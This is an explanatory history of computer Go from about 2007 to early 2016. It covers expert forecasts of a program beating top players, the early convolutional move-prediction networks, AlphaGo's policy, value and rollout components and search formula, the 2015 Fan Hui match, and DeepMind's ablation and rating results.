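| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | About 2017 | 1 year too late |
| Hearn, from hardware alone | 2008 | 2040 | 24 years too late |
| Hearn's intuition | 2008 | About 2018 | 2 years too late |
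| Levy | From the 1990s on | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling | Early 2015 | By 2020 | Correct |
| Median voter in phillip1882's poll | 2015 | 2025 | 9 years too late |

Schaeffer and colleagues cannot be scored. They believed in July 2014 that programs would "eventually" match the best human players, and gave no date.

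### Forecasting platforms

The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* on 22 December 2015 (Adrian, 2015). AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but DeepMind had not yet announced it. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) puts the forecast at 30% before the announcement and 90% after it. The question closed at 90%, with 131 forecasters, and resolved as yes.

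Forecasts of the Lee match all date from after that announcement, so they test how well people read the new evidence. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February and drew 571 forecasters. On 8 March, the day before the first game, their combined forecast was a 65% chance of an AlphaGo win, and the Metaculus forecast was 64%. Good Judgment Open's final forecast of 98% is not very informative, because AlphaGo was two games up when the question closed. Some individual users had given much lower forecasts, including one of about 8% and another of 10%.

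Go professionals were mostly more confident in Lee Sedol. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, had predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to a University of British Columbia commentary. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, told Scientific American that each side had a 50% chance. After two games the forecasters overcorrected. They put the probability at 25% on the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, and he won the fourth game.

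### Was the win a decade early?

Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo beat a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". DeepMind had made a similar claim about the Fan Hui match in January 2016. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated it that March, and Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, as saying that experts had expected it to take ten more years.

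None of these statements refers to a survey, and nobody seems to have conducted a systematic one before the match. Hearn came closest in early 2009, when he ran what he called "not a very scientific" poll, asking the computer-Go mailing list how long it would take a program to beat any professional and how long to beat the best ones routinely. Replies on the list to his calculations mentioned about ten years and, for professional-level programs, up to 20, or 2018 to 2029.

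Coulom's guess was later presented as an expert consensus. He had spoken for himself, with a "maybe" and a disclaimer. When the website Big Think summarised the *Wired* report, it wrote "Experts predict" and changed "maybe ten years" to "at least 10 years".

The win came eight years earlier than Coulom and Bostrom had forecast, so "a decade" is a fair round number for the two most prominent forecasts of 2014. Levy's forecast would justify a much larger number. "Many experts" overstates the record, since Hsu, Yamashita and Bowling were all within a few years of the right date. "Thought possible" is also too strong for Coulom, who gave a best guess, not an earliest date.

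People had also begun to expect a win sooner before AlphaGo became public, as Facebook and Google began to apply neural networks to Go. If the chance of a win is the same every year, an even chance within ten years implies about 7% for the next twelve months. The 30% on Metaculus implies an even chance within two years. The Metaculus question required a win only over a professional, not a champion, but DeepMind's first claim was also of a win over a professional.

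## The first strong neural networks for Go, 2014 to January 2016

By 2013 programs could predict about 41% of the moves in games between strong amateurs, up from the 34.9% Coulom reached in 2007. These predictions helped guide a search but did not make a good player on their own. Clark and Storkey (2014) recall in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* that earlier predictors lost to GNU Go or played around 10 to 15 kyu. In December 2014 Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, and a separate group at DeepMind and Google described much larger neural networks. Both groups' networks easily beat GNU Go without looking ahead.

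### From board to move

Both groups used convolutional networks, which had transformed image recognition since 2012. The network takes the board as a stack of 19 × 19 grids, or planes, each recording one fact about every point. Clark and Storkey used eight planes. Three mark the player's own stones according to whether their chain has one, two, or at least three liberties, and three do the same for the opponent's. Another marks a point where the ko rule forbids a move, and the last marks the area beyond the edge of the board.

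The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across these planes. At each point it multiplies the nearby values by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have a weight of 1 on the four points adjacent to its centre in the plane for enemy chains with one liberty, and −4 at its centre in every plane that marks stones. Its output would be positive only at empty points where a move would capture stones, because an empty point next to a one-liberty chain must be that chain's last liberty.

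Each filter produces a new plane, and the next layer applies its own filters to those planes. Every layer widens the area that can affect a point's score. In a typical two-layer network that Sutskever and Nair trained in 2008, this area extended five lines from the point in each direction, compared with about 13 in DeepMind's twelve-layer network.

The last layer gives each point i a score z_i, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

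p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Training starts with random weights, runs the network on positions from games between human experts, and adjusts the weights each time to make the expert's move more probable. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the expert played the third. Training then changes their scores by amounts in the proportion −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. Researchers measure accuracy as the share of positions, in games held back from training, where the network's most probable move is the one the expert played.

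### The Edinburgh and DeepMind networks

Clark and Storkey trained their eight-layer network in four days on one consumer graphics card. They trained it separately on 81,000 professional games and on 86,000 games between strong players on KGS, each collection holding about 16.5 million positions. The network predicted 41.1% of moves in the professional games and 44.4% in the KGS games. They estimated its strength at 4 to 5 kyu from its results against other programs.

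Clark and Storkey deliberately withheld the opponent's previous moves from their networks. Experts often reply close to the last move, so knowing that move improves prediction. Without it, the accuracy of Sutskever and Nair's network fell from 34.6% to 21.8%. But a program that has learned to reply nearby may follow a weak opponent into a part of the board that doesn't matter. Results from two small networks are consistent with this. One of Clark and Storkey's predicted only 36.8% of moves but beat GNU Go in about 70% of games. A DeepMind network that received the move history predicted 37.5% and won 3.4%. The networks differed in other ways too, and DeepMind tested on KGS moves, which are easier to predict, so this is only weak evidence.

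The DeepMind and Google group had far more computing power. For *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues used 50 graphics processors (GPUs) to train a network on 27.4 million positions from KGS games, and kept another 2 million for testing. The network's 36 input planes included how many stones a move would capture, how recently each stone had been played, and the rank of the player to move. The rank planes let the network learn from weaker players' games without playing like them. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when set to imitate a 1 dan player and 68% when set to imitate a 9 dan player.

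The best network from Maddison and colleagues, which had twelve layers, predicted 55.2% of moves. Aja Huang, a 6-dan amateur who wrote the program Erica, predicted 52%, with a margin of error of about six points because the sample was small. Depth accounted for much of the improvement. With 128 filters in each layer, a three-layer network predicted 48.0% of moves and beat GNU Go in 62% of games. Six layers raised those figures to 51.2% and 84%, and twelve layers raised them to 55.2% and 97%. Larger networks also benefited less from built-in constraints. Clark and Storkey had gained almost two points of accuracy by forcing their filters to respect the board's symmetry, while Maddison and colleagues gained one point from a similar constraint with three layers and nothing with six.

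A network could predict moves as well as a 6 dan player and still play worse than one. Many moves are easy to guess, but a player who guesses those and misses the one that saves a large group still loses. Maddison and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes played as if it had misjudged which large groups were alive.

### Facebook's darkforest

Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University began work on a Go program called darkforest in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Their network, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), had twelve layers, like DeepMind's, but at least twice as many filters in each, at 384. They trained it on four GPUs in a single machine. It performed well after about two weeks, and much longer training raised its accuracy to 57.1%.

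Their main new idea was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one. It used only the first prediction when playing, but learning to anticipate the replies was meant to make it favour plans over isolated moves. Its accuracy in predicting the next move hardly changed, but its win rate against Pachi rose by 10 to 15 percentage points.

The table gives the share of games that each network won without search. The Facebook columns show the first version, darkforest, and the best version, darkfores2, which predicted three moves and learned from professional games.

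| Opponent | Edinburgh | DeepMind | darkforest | darkfores2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 87% | 97% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Pachi, 10,000 rollouts a move | – | 47% | 67% | 94% |
| Pachi, 100,000 rollouts a move | – | 11% | 23% | 74% |
| Fuego, 10,000 rollouts a move | – | 23% | 87% | 99% |
| Fuego, 100,000 rollouts a move | – | 13% | 52% | 91% |
| Fuego 1.1, 10 seconds a move on two cores | 14% | 33% | – | 93% |

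The comparison in the rows with fixed rollouts somewhat favors Facebook, at least for Fuego, because DeepMind played against a newer version of that program. The last row uses the same version throughout, though on different processors.

Much of Facebook's lead over DeepMind probably came from its larger network. Tian and Zhu also trained a smaller one, with 144 filters per layer and about as many weights as DeepMind's. Against Pachi with 10,000 rollouts, it won 43% of games when Pachi could search during its opponent's turn and 56% when it could not. DeepMind's network won 47%, which is between the two, but Maddison and colleagues do not specify which setting they used.

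People could play the Facebook networks on KGS from August 2015. The first version performed like a 1-dan or 2-dan player in about 2,000 unrated games, in which some opponents may not have tried hard. By early 2016 darkfores2 held a stable 3-dan rank, still without search. It lost mostly in local fights, by failing to make two eyes or by losing a capturing race with a large group.

### Combining networks with search

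Search could correct some of these mistakes, but the networks were slow. DeepMind's network could evaluate about 850 positions a second on one GPU, while the search on the same machine played 47,000 rollouts a second. Maddison and colleagues therefore let the search continue while the network evaluated positions, and added the move probabilities to the tree when they arrived. With 100,000 rollouts a move, the network and search together beat the network alone in 87% of games.

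Tian and Zhu instead made the search wait for the network at every new position and then consider only the few moves the network rated highest. Ten moves with three candidates each give 59,049 possible sequences, fewer than the 62,500 that two moves give with 250 candidates each. With only 1,000 rollouts a move, darkforest with search beat darkforest without it in 92% of games when limited to three candidates, and in 85% when allowed twenty. But like Bouzy's early search trees, the method could never find the one move that saved a group if that move was not among the candidates.

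The full version, darkfmcts3, used 44 GPUs and 75,000 rollouts a move, and held a stable 5-dan rank on KGS. It won one game and lost one against a Korean 6-dan professional who gave it a four-stone handicap.

An even larger version came third in a KGS tournament on 10 January 2016. *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016) records that it ran out of time against Zen in a winning position. Tian and Zhu blame a bug and say that it would otherwise have come first. Beating Zen would have put it level on six wins with DolBaram, a Korean program that had beaten it in the previous round. Zen and DolBaram took the top two places on 64 and 18 ordinary processor cores, with no GPUs listed. Aya and HiraBot, which both used neural networks, came fifth and sixth, so a network did not yet guarantee an advantage over the best conventional programs.

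Later that month, Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan. It reportedly improved because of added neural networks, but its rank alone is not enough to separate their effect from that of other changes.

### No usable estimate of who was winning

A move predictor ranks the moves within one position. Its probabilities add up to 100% whether the player is far ahead or far behind, so they cannot show which of two positions is better. The search has to compare positions reached by different sequences of moves, and DeepMind's and Facebook's programs still did this with rollouts, which misjudged capturing races as before.

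Every game record includes a result, so the records can be used to train a network to predict the winner instead of the next move. But the 29.4 million positions in DeepMind's collection came from only 160,000 games, and the 180 or so positions from each game share one result. A network can therefore reduce its training error by memorising games, without learning to judge positions. *AlphaGo*, a set of course notes from the University of Alberta, identifies this as the problem that DeepMind had to overcome.

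In February 2015 Detlef Schmicker, a hobby programmer, described another approach on the computer-Go mailing list. He took 800,000 positions, had his program oakfoam play 500 rollouts from each, and trained a network like Clark and Storkey's to predict the territory and the final margin. Adding up the probabilities of all margins larger than komi gave Black's chance of winning. He hoped to get the equivalent of about 1,000 rollouts in the computing time of two. The territory predictions were reasonable, but the winning chances seemed too high. Even a perfect version would have reproduced the rollouts' mistakes, because all of its training data came from rollouts.

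Researchers had already built neural networks that evaluated Go positions. In 1994 Schraudolph and colleagues trained a small one through self-play to predict territory, and the later program NeuroGo reached about 13 kyu on the full board. But nobody had published one that worked at dan level. *Computer Go Using Deep Learning*, a Japanese review by Takeshi Ito and Masakazu Muramatsu (2016), describes the move predictors of 2014 and 2015 as an omen of AlphaGo, but says Go programmers were startled that DeepMind had built a network to evaluate positions.

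### What was public before the announcement

About half of AlphaGo's design had been public for a year when Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the program on 27 January 2016. Maddison and three colleagues, all of them also AlphaGo authors, had published the move predictor, the collection of games and a way to feed the predictions into a search running in parallel. Clark and Storkey had proposed the same combination and suggested adding reinforcement learning, in which a program improves from the results of its own play. The idea was simple enough for two undergraduates, Paisarnsrisomsuk and Wiratchotisatian (2015), in *UCT-Enhanced Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Move Recommendation in Go*, to make it their final project in April 2015. Facebook's move predictor was as accurate as AlphaGo's, which scored 57.0%.

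The other half, a working network for judging positions and self-play on a scale large enough to train it, was new to outsiders. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues, Petr Baudiš, who co-wrote Pachi, considered what a small team would need to copy these. He thought the best open-source predictor had an accuracy of about 50%, and that closing the gap to AlphaGo's was important for playing strength. The position-judging network was the larger obstacle. By his reading, it had taken 30 million games of self-play and 50 GPU-weeks of training, and he thought even a tenth of this would be difficult for an individual programmer. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, was more hopeful and expected several programs to reach a similar strength within a year by very similar methods.

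Small teams could therefore build a dan-level player, but not yet one that challenged professionals without a handicap. Darkforest's even score with a four-stone handicap roughly matched Zen's 2012 result, which Zen had achieved without a neural network. However, Zen's developers had needed years, while Tian and Zhu took about eight months with Facebook's hardware and some engineering help.

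## How the first AlphaGo worked and how it beat Fan Hui, October 2015

AlphaGo combined a move predictor much like those of 2014 with a network that could estimate who was winning, which other teams still lacked. Silver and colleagues trained four components.

| Component | Training data | Training time | Task during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | 28.4 million positions from human games on KGS | About three weeks on 50 GPUs | Suggests moves for the search to try |
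| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games on the Tygem server | Not given | Plays simulated games to the end |
| Reinforced policy network | 1.28 million games of self-play | One day on 50 GPUs | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play | One week on 50 GPUs | Estimates who will win |

DeepMind needed the reinforced network to play the games used to train the value network, but did not use it to choose moves against Fan Hui. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* gives longer training times for the two policy networks, four weeks and one week. The presentation dates from after March 2016 and may describe a later version of AlphaGo.

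### Imitating human players

The supervised policy network learned to predict the moves of 6-dan to 9-dan players on KGS. It had 13 layers, with 192 filters in each of the first twelve. DeepMind kept one million of the 29.4 million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest, using all eight rotations and reflections of each position.

The published accuracy of 57.0% came from a larger network with 256 filters per layer, which averaged its predictions over the board's eight orientations and took 55 milliseconds per position. The network that played Fan Hui took only 5 milliseconds and predicted 55.4% of moves, barely more than the 55.2% that Maddison and colleagues had reached in 2014. Speed mattered more than accuracy once the program searched. The slower version won 69% of games against the match network when neither side searched, but only 5% when used inside AlphaGo's search.

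The network's input had 48 planes. DeepMind also trained versions with fewer planes and played them against the match network, again without search. A network given only the positions of the stones predicted 47.6% of moves and won 25% of these games. Adding how recently each stone had been played raised accuracy to 54.7% but raised the win rate only to 30%. Adding liberties left accuracy unchanged and raised the win rate to 38%. This supports Clark and Storkey's suspicion that information about the latest moves improves a network's predictions of expert moves more than it improves its play.

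Some of the input planes contained ready-made Go analysis. Two gave the results of reading out ladders, zigzag chases in which one side threatens to capture with every move. Another marked the legal moves that would not fill the player's own eyes. Silver and colleagues write that the networks learned "purely through general-purpose" methods, which is true of their weights but not of these inputs.

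Rollouts needed a much faster way to choose moves than the policy network. The rollout policy added up learned weights for small patterns, such as the 3 × 3 area around a possible move and a 12-point diamond around the opponent's last one, and turned the totals into probabilities. It predicted only 24.2% of expert moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds. A single processor thread could play about 1,000 simulated games a second, whereas the policy network would have taken about a second to play one. AlphaGo also stored likely moves from its search tree and usually repeated them when the same local pattern came up in a rollout.

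### Learning from self-play

Training a network to imitate experts does not reward it for winning, so DeepMind copied the supervised network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because against a single opponent it could have learned tricks that worked only against that opponent. DeepMind added a new version to the pool of opponents after every 500 rounds of 128 games.

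Each game had a result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every move a that the network had made in a position s, training changed its weights ρ in the direction

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ.

The derivative gives the direction that makes the move more probable, as in supervised training. Multiplying it by z makes every move of a won game more probable and every move of a lost game less probable. The result of one game is weak evidence about any single move, since lost games contain good moves too, but over 1.28 million games good moves occur more often in wins.

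After a day of this training, the reinforced network beat the supervised one in more than 80% of games, a lead of about 240 Elo points. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations a move and ranked at 2 dan on KGS. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* puts the network at about 3 dan. Silver and colleagues compare the 85% with the 11% that DeepMind's 2014 network had scored. Much of that gain may not come from self-play, since Facebook's darkfores2, which had learned only from human games, won 74% against Pachi at the same number of simulations.

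### Training the value network

The value network has nearly the same structure as the policy networks, but it outputs a single number v between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of (z − v)², the squared difference between the result z and the prediction v.

DeepMind first trained the value network on complete KGS games. The average error fell to 0.19 on the training games, but never below 0.37 on games the network had not seen. The network was memorising games because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result.

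DeepMind's solution was to use just one position from each game, which meant producing 30 million new games. A program generated each of them in three stages:

1. It drew a random number U between 1 and 450, and the supervised network played the first U − 1 moves.
2. It played one legal move completely at random.
3. The reinforced network played both sides until the end of the game.

Only the position immediately after the random move went into the training data, together with the game's result. The first two stages made the positions more varied, which matters because a search also has to judge positions that follow bad moves. The third stage made each result a fair sample of what happens when the strongest policy plays on from that position. The value network's error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it had memorised very little.

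Silver and colleagues do not say how much computing the 30 million games took. At 5 milliseconds a move and 200 moves a game, playing them would have taken one GPU almost a year or 50 GPUs a week, and less time if each GPU processed many positions at once.

The value network predicts who would win if two copies of the reinforced network finished the game, so it can reproduce their errors. DeepMind compared its accuracy on human games with that of the average result of 100 rollouts. The value network was consistently more accurate than rollouts played by the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the reinforced network, which took 15,000 times more computation.

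### Searching with the networks

For each move from a position in its search tree, AlphaGo stores the policy network's probability P, the number N of simulations that have tried the move, and their average value Q, on the scale from −1 to +1. At each step of a simulation it selects the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N),

where ΣN is the total number of simulations over all moves from that position and c is 5. This is a variant of PUCT, a form of the UCT rule that adds a predictor. In UCT the exploration bonus depends only on the visit counts. Here it is also proportional to the probability that the network gave the move in advance.

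Suppose a position has had 100 simulations, divided among three moves. The square root of 100 is 10, so each bonus is 50 · P / (1 + N).

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

AlphaGo selects B. Move A has a better average, but the search has already tried it more often than its higher probability justifies. Move C has the best average, though from only two simulations, and the network gives it a low probability. If B's average stays at 0.05, B's total falls below C's after seven more simulations, and the search returns to C. A low probability therefore delays a move but doesn't exclude it, whereas Facebook's program never examined moves outside its short list. UCT would choose C at this point, but it would first have had to try each of the 250 or so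 legal moves at least once.

AlphaGo adds a new position to the tree once more than 40 simulations have tried the move that leads to it. It adjusts this threshold so that it does not add positions faster than the GPUs can process them. A simpler pattern-based policy supplies temporary move probabilities until the policy network's are ready.

Each simulation ends in a position at the edge of the tree, called a leaf. The value network estimates the leaf's value v, the rollout policy plays the game out from there to a result z, and AlphaGo combines the two:

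V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z.

DeepMind set λ to 0.5, giving v and the rollout result equal weight. If v is 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · (−1) = −0.3. AlphaGo then includes V in the average for each move that led to the leaf. In practice the rollout usually finishes before the GPU returns v, so AlphaGo keeps separate averages for the two and mixes them when it calculates Q.

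When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. It searches for longer if a different move has the highest average value, and it keeps searching while its opponent thinks. It resigns when its best move has a Q below −0.8, equivalent to a 10% chance of winning. DeepMind left out RAVE, which most earlier programs used, because it seemed to add nothing once the policy network supplied probabilities.

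### Why the weaker policy network guided the search

AlphaGo took the probabilities P from the supervised network and played better that way, although the reinforced network was a much stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

The selection rule shows why this concentration could hurt the search. Suppose the search has tried only the network's top move, and that move's average value is zero. An untried move also starts at zero, so the search first tries it when the number of simulations roughly equals the ratio of the two moves' probabilities. If the network gives the top move 50% and the other move 10%, that takes about five simulations. If it gives them 97% and 0.5%, it takes nearly 200. When the top move is a mistake, more concentrated probabilities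 therefore make the search spend many more simulations on it, and deep in the tree the search may never try the alternative.

The value network, by contrast, worked better when trained on the reinforced network's games than on the supervised network's. It has to predict results under good play, and a varied choice of moves doesn't help with that. Silver and colleagues give no win rates for either comparison, so the size of these effects is unknown.

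### The match in London

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional living in Bordeaux, had won the European Championship three years running. He told Google Arts & Culture that he arrived at DeepMind's offices very confident, since no program had come close to beating a professional. Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match. He had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the job was. According to his report in the British Go Journal (2016), he had played AlphaGo beforehand and lost by about 17 points. He thought it was clearly dan strength but was not convinced it was professional strength.

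From 5 to 9 October 2015, Fan played AlphaGo without a handicap in a formal game each morning and an informal one each afternoon. In the formal games, each side had one hour, followed by three 30-second overtime periods. A player in overtime keeps a period by moving within 30 seconds and loses on time after using up all three. The informal games had only the overtime periods. Fan had chosen these conditions, and both sides agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. The games were played on a physical board, with Aja Huang of DeepMind placing AlphaGo's stones.

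| Date | Winner of the formal game | Winner of the informal game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | AlphaGo, by 2.5 points | Fan Hui |
| 6 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo |
| 7 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo |
| 8 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo |
| 9 October | AlphaGo | Fan Hui |

AlphaGo won the match 5–0 and the informal games 3–2. All the games except the first ended in resignation. The British Go Journal gives the margin of the first game as 1.5 points, but the 2.5 points given in the paper by Silver and colleagues is more likely to be correct. Under Chinese rules the two sides' scores normally add up to 361 before komi, so with a komi of 7.5 White can win by 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5 points but not by 1.5.

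The first game was quiet, and Fan lost it narrowly in the endgame. He then changed his strategy and fought more. Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* describes serious mistakes on both sides. AlphaGo erred at move 45 of the second game, and Fan missed the refutation. In the third game AlphaGo gave away a very large corner and then played a move that Manning calls "particularly crass". Fan was well ahead until he overreached at move 65, and he was so upset that he had to go out for a walk. In the fourth game he invaded too deeply and had two weak groups as a result. In the fifth he was more than 20 points behind when he resigned.

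AlphaGo could therefore be outplayed for long stretches, but it recovered when Fan made mistakes. The result is still reasonably good evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. An equal opponent would win five games out of five about 3% of the time, and at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. It is less certain how much stronger AlphaGo was, and Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the first four games, couldn't tell.

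Fan thought he would have done better with more time. In the first game he used up his hour and reached his last overtime period, while AlphaGo took about 45 minutes. Yet both his wins came in the faster, informal games. That may well be chance, since he won only two games of ten. If the time limits made no difference, both wins would fall among the five informal games 22% of the time.

### Secrecy and the announcement

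DeepMind kept the result secret for almost four months. It submitted its paper to *Nature* in November. That month, American Go E-Journal's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015) reported that Demis Hassabis, when asked about Go, had promised "quite a big surprise" within a few months. By then DeepMind was planning a match against a top Asian player and had asked the British Go Association for help. The spring issue of the British Go Journal (2016) recounts that *Nature* also asked the association's president, Jon Diamond, to review the paper, except for its technical computing content. Revisions prompted by reviewers' comments delayed publication. *Nature* accepted the paper on 5 January, and the news became public at 6 p.m. on 27 January 2016.

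Hassabis said at the announcement that AlphaGo had been "stronger than perhaps we were expecting" (Le Roux, 2016, *Game over?*). In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan compared the program to a wall and said that if nobody had told him it was a computer, he might have taken it for a strong but slightly strange human player. Manning, who had expected Fan to win, could not tell from the moves which side was the computer. He said earlier programs would play sensibly and then suddenly stop playing coherently.

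Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players". Their evidence did not establish this, because Fan was the only professional in their tests and ranked far below the best. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved checkers, told *Nature* that this was "not yet a Deep Blue moment". He thought it quite possible that AlphaGo would match the top players within a year or two, given more work and computing power, but he would have bet on Lee Sedol to win their match in March 2016. Lee put the October version at top amateur level and thought he could give it a handicap of one or two stones.

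Professionals who studied the games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto. Even at 10% a game, it would win a five-game match less than 1% of the time. But the games they had studied would be five months old by March, and DeepMind had continued to improve the program.

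## What the networks, the search and the hardware each added to the first AlphaGo

The match against Fan Hui tested the complete AlphaGo system, running on a cluster of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. To measure what each part contributed, DeepMind held tournaments among AlphaGo, older Go programs, versions of AlphaGo with parts missing, and versions on more or less hardware. Silver and colleagues published the ratings and the win rates used to calculate them.

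### AlphaGo against the older programs

Each program had up to five seconds a move. Each one except the cluster version ran on a single machine of the same specification and used as much of the hardware as it could. Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi also played with four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under DeepMind's rules.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | KGS rank | Elo rating | Rating with four stones | AlphaGo's wins when giving four stones |
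|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, cluster | 1,202 | 176 | – | 3,140 | – | – |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | – | 2,890 | – | – |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 6 dan | 1,929 | 2,526 | 77% |
| Zen | 8 | – | 6 dan | 1,888 | 2,413 | 86% |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 2 dan | 1,298 | 1,756 | 99% |
| Fuego | 16 | – | – | 1,148 | – | – |
| GNU Go | 1 | – | 5 kyu | 431 | – | – |

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against these programs, and the cluster version won all of its games. Handicap games give a better estimate of the gap than such lopsided scores. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone had three free moves, which is equivalent to a lead of 210 Elo points. The free moves had raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or 199 each, so about one more would have made the games even. AlphaGo was therefore about four ranks stronger than Crazy Stone. The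 same calculation puts it nearly five ranks above Zen. The cluster version was about one rank stronger than the single-machine version.

Since Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS, AlphaGo on one machine would have been about 10 or 11 dan if the server's ranks went that high. The best programs of 2013 had been about four stones weaker than a top professional and had hardly improved since, so by this reckoning AlphaGo had almost closed the gap. Lee Sedol thought AlphaGo was weaker than that.

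Two programmers disagreed about what AlphaGo's four-stone handicap results showed in the mailing-list thread on the paper by Silver and colleagues. Aja Huang of DeepMind thought the results suggested that AlphaGo might be much better than Crazy Stone and Zen at tactics. Petr Baudiš replied that those programs were bad at capturing races and at life and death, so they would fail to punish AlphaGo's mistakes there. If he was right, AlphaGo was weaker against professionals than its lead over other programs suggested.

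### Removing one part at a time

DeepMind also tested the single-machine version with the policy network, the value network and the rollouts removed one or two at a time, a method called ablation.

| Version | Elo rating | Games won against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 | 100% |
| No value network | 2,416 | 98% |
| No rollouts | 2,177 | 74% |
| No policy network | 2,077 | 80% |
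| Value network only | 1,655 | 36% |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 | 8% |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 | 5% |

Any two of the three parts made a stronger program than Crazy Stone or Zen but, judging by the ratings, no single part did. Removing the policy network lowered the rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts by 713 and removing the value network by 474. Each figure is the loss when the other two parts are still there, so the three can't be shares of a total, although Darren Cook, a programmer who quoted them in the same thread, called each one the value of the missing component. They add up to 2,000 points, but the complete program was rated only 1,433 points above the version with rollouts alone.

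The version without the policy network still used AlphaGo's simpler pattern-based policy to help choose moves. The 813 points therefore measure how much better the network was than learned patterns. A search with no guidance would presumably have lost more points.

Removing a network also freed hardware. The complete program ran the policy network on two GPUs and the value network on six, while the version without a value network ran the policy network on all eight. The 474-point difference therefore measures the benefit of using six GPUs for a value network rather than for the policy network. The difference might have been larger if those six GPUs had been left idle.

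The quality of the policy network mattered too. DeepMind put differently trained policy networks into AlphaGo's search and played them against the match version. A network that received only the positions of the stones won 15% of these games, a deficit of about 300 rating points. Adding how recently each stone had been played raised this to 34%. Doubling the number of filters per layer from 128 to 256 raised the win rate only from 53% to 55%, because the larger network's predictions were better but took two and a half times as long to compute.

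### Credit depends on the order

The number of rating points a network adds depends on which parts the program already has. With rollouts alone, the program is rated 1,457. Adding the policy network first raises the rating to 2,416, and the value network then raises it to 2,890, the rating of the complete AlphaGo. If the value network is added first, the rating rises from 1,457 to 2,077, and the policy network then raises it to 2,890.

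| Network | Gain if added first | Gain if added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 959 | 813 | 886 |
| Value network | 620 | 474 | 547 |

Each network adds 146 fewer points when the other is already present, so their benefits overlap a little. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each network's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. By this rule, the policy network accounts for 62% of the 1,433 points and the value network for 38%.

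These shares are measured with rollouts already in the program. The value network alone rates 1,655, and adding the policy network before rollouts raises that by only 522 points. Rollouts add 422 points without the policy network and 713 with it. One reason for the difference may be that AlphaGo reused moves from its search tree in its rollouts, so a policy network that improved the tree also improved the rollouts. Rollouts, which Go programs had relied on since 2006, therefore still added more to AlphaGo's rating than the new value network did when each was added last.

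AlphaGo was also weak with rollouts alone, 472 points below Crazy Stone, the best older program, even though it ran on 48 processors to Crazy Stone's 32. Silver and colleagues explain that their rollouts contained less handcrafted knowledge than those of the leading programs because DeepMind relied on the tree and the policy network for good moves. Part of the gain from the networks therefore made up this deficit. The full program on one machine was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone.

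AlphaGo achieved about half of that gain, 487 points, without the value network. That version combined a move predictor and rollouts in one search, as Maddison and colleagues had described in 2014 and Facebook had done in darkforest. Darkforest's strongest KGS version used 44 GPUs and held 5 dan, one rank below Zen, while AlphaGo without the value network beat Zen in 98% of games on eight GPUs. Facebook's slower and more restrictive search probably accounts for some of this difference.

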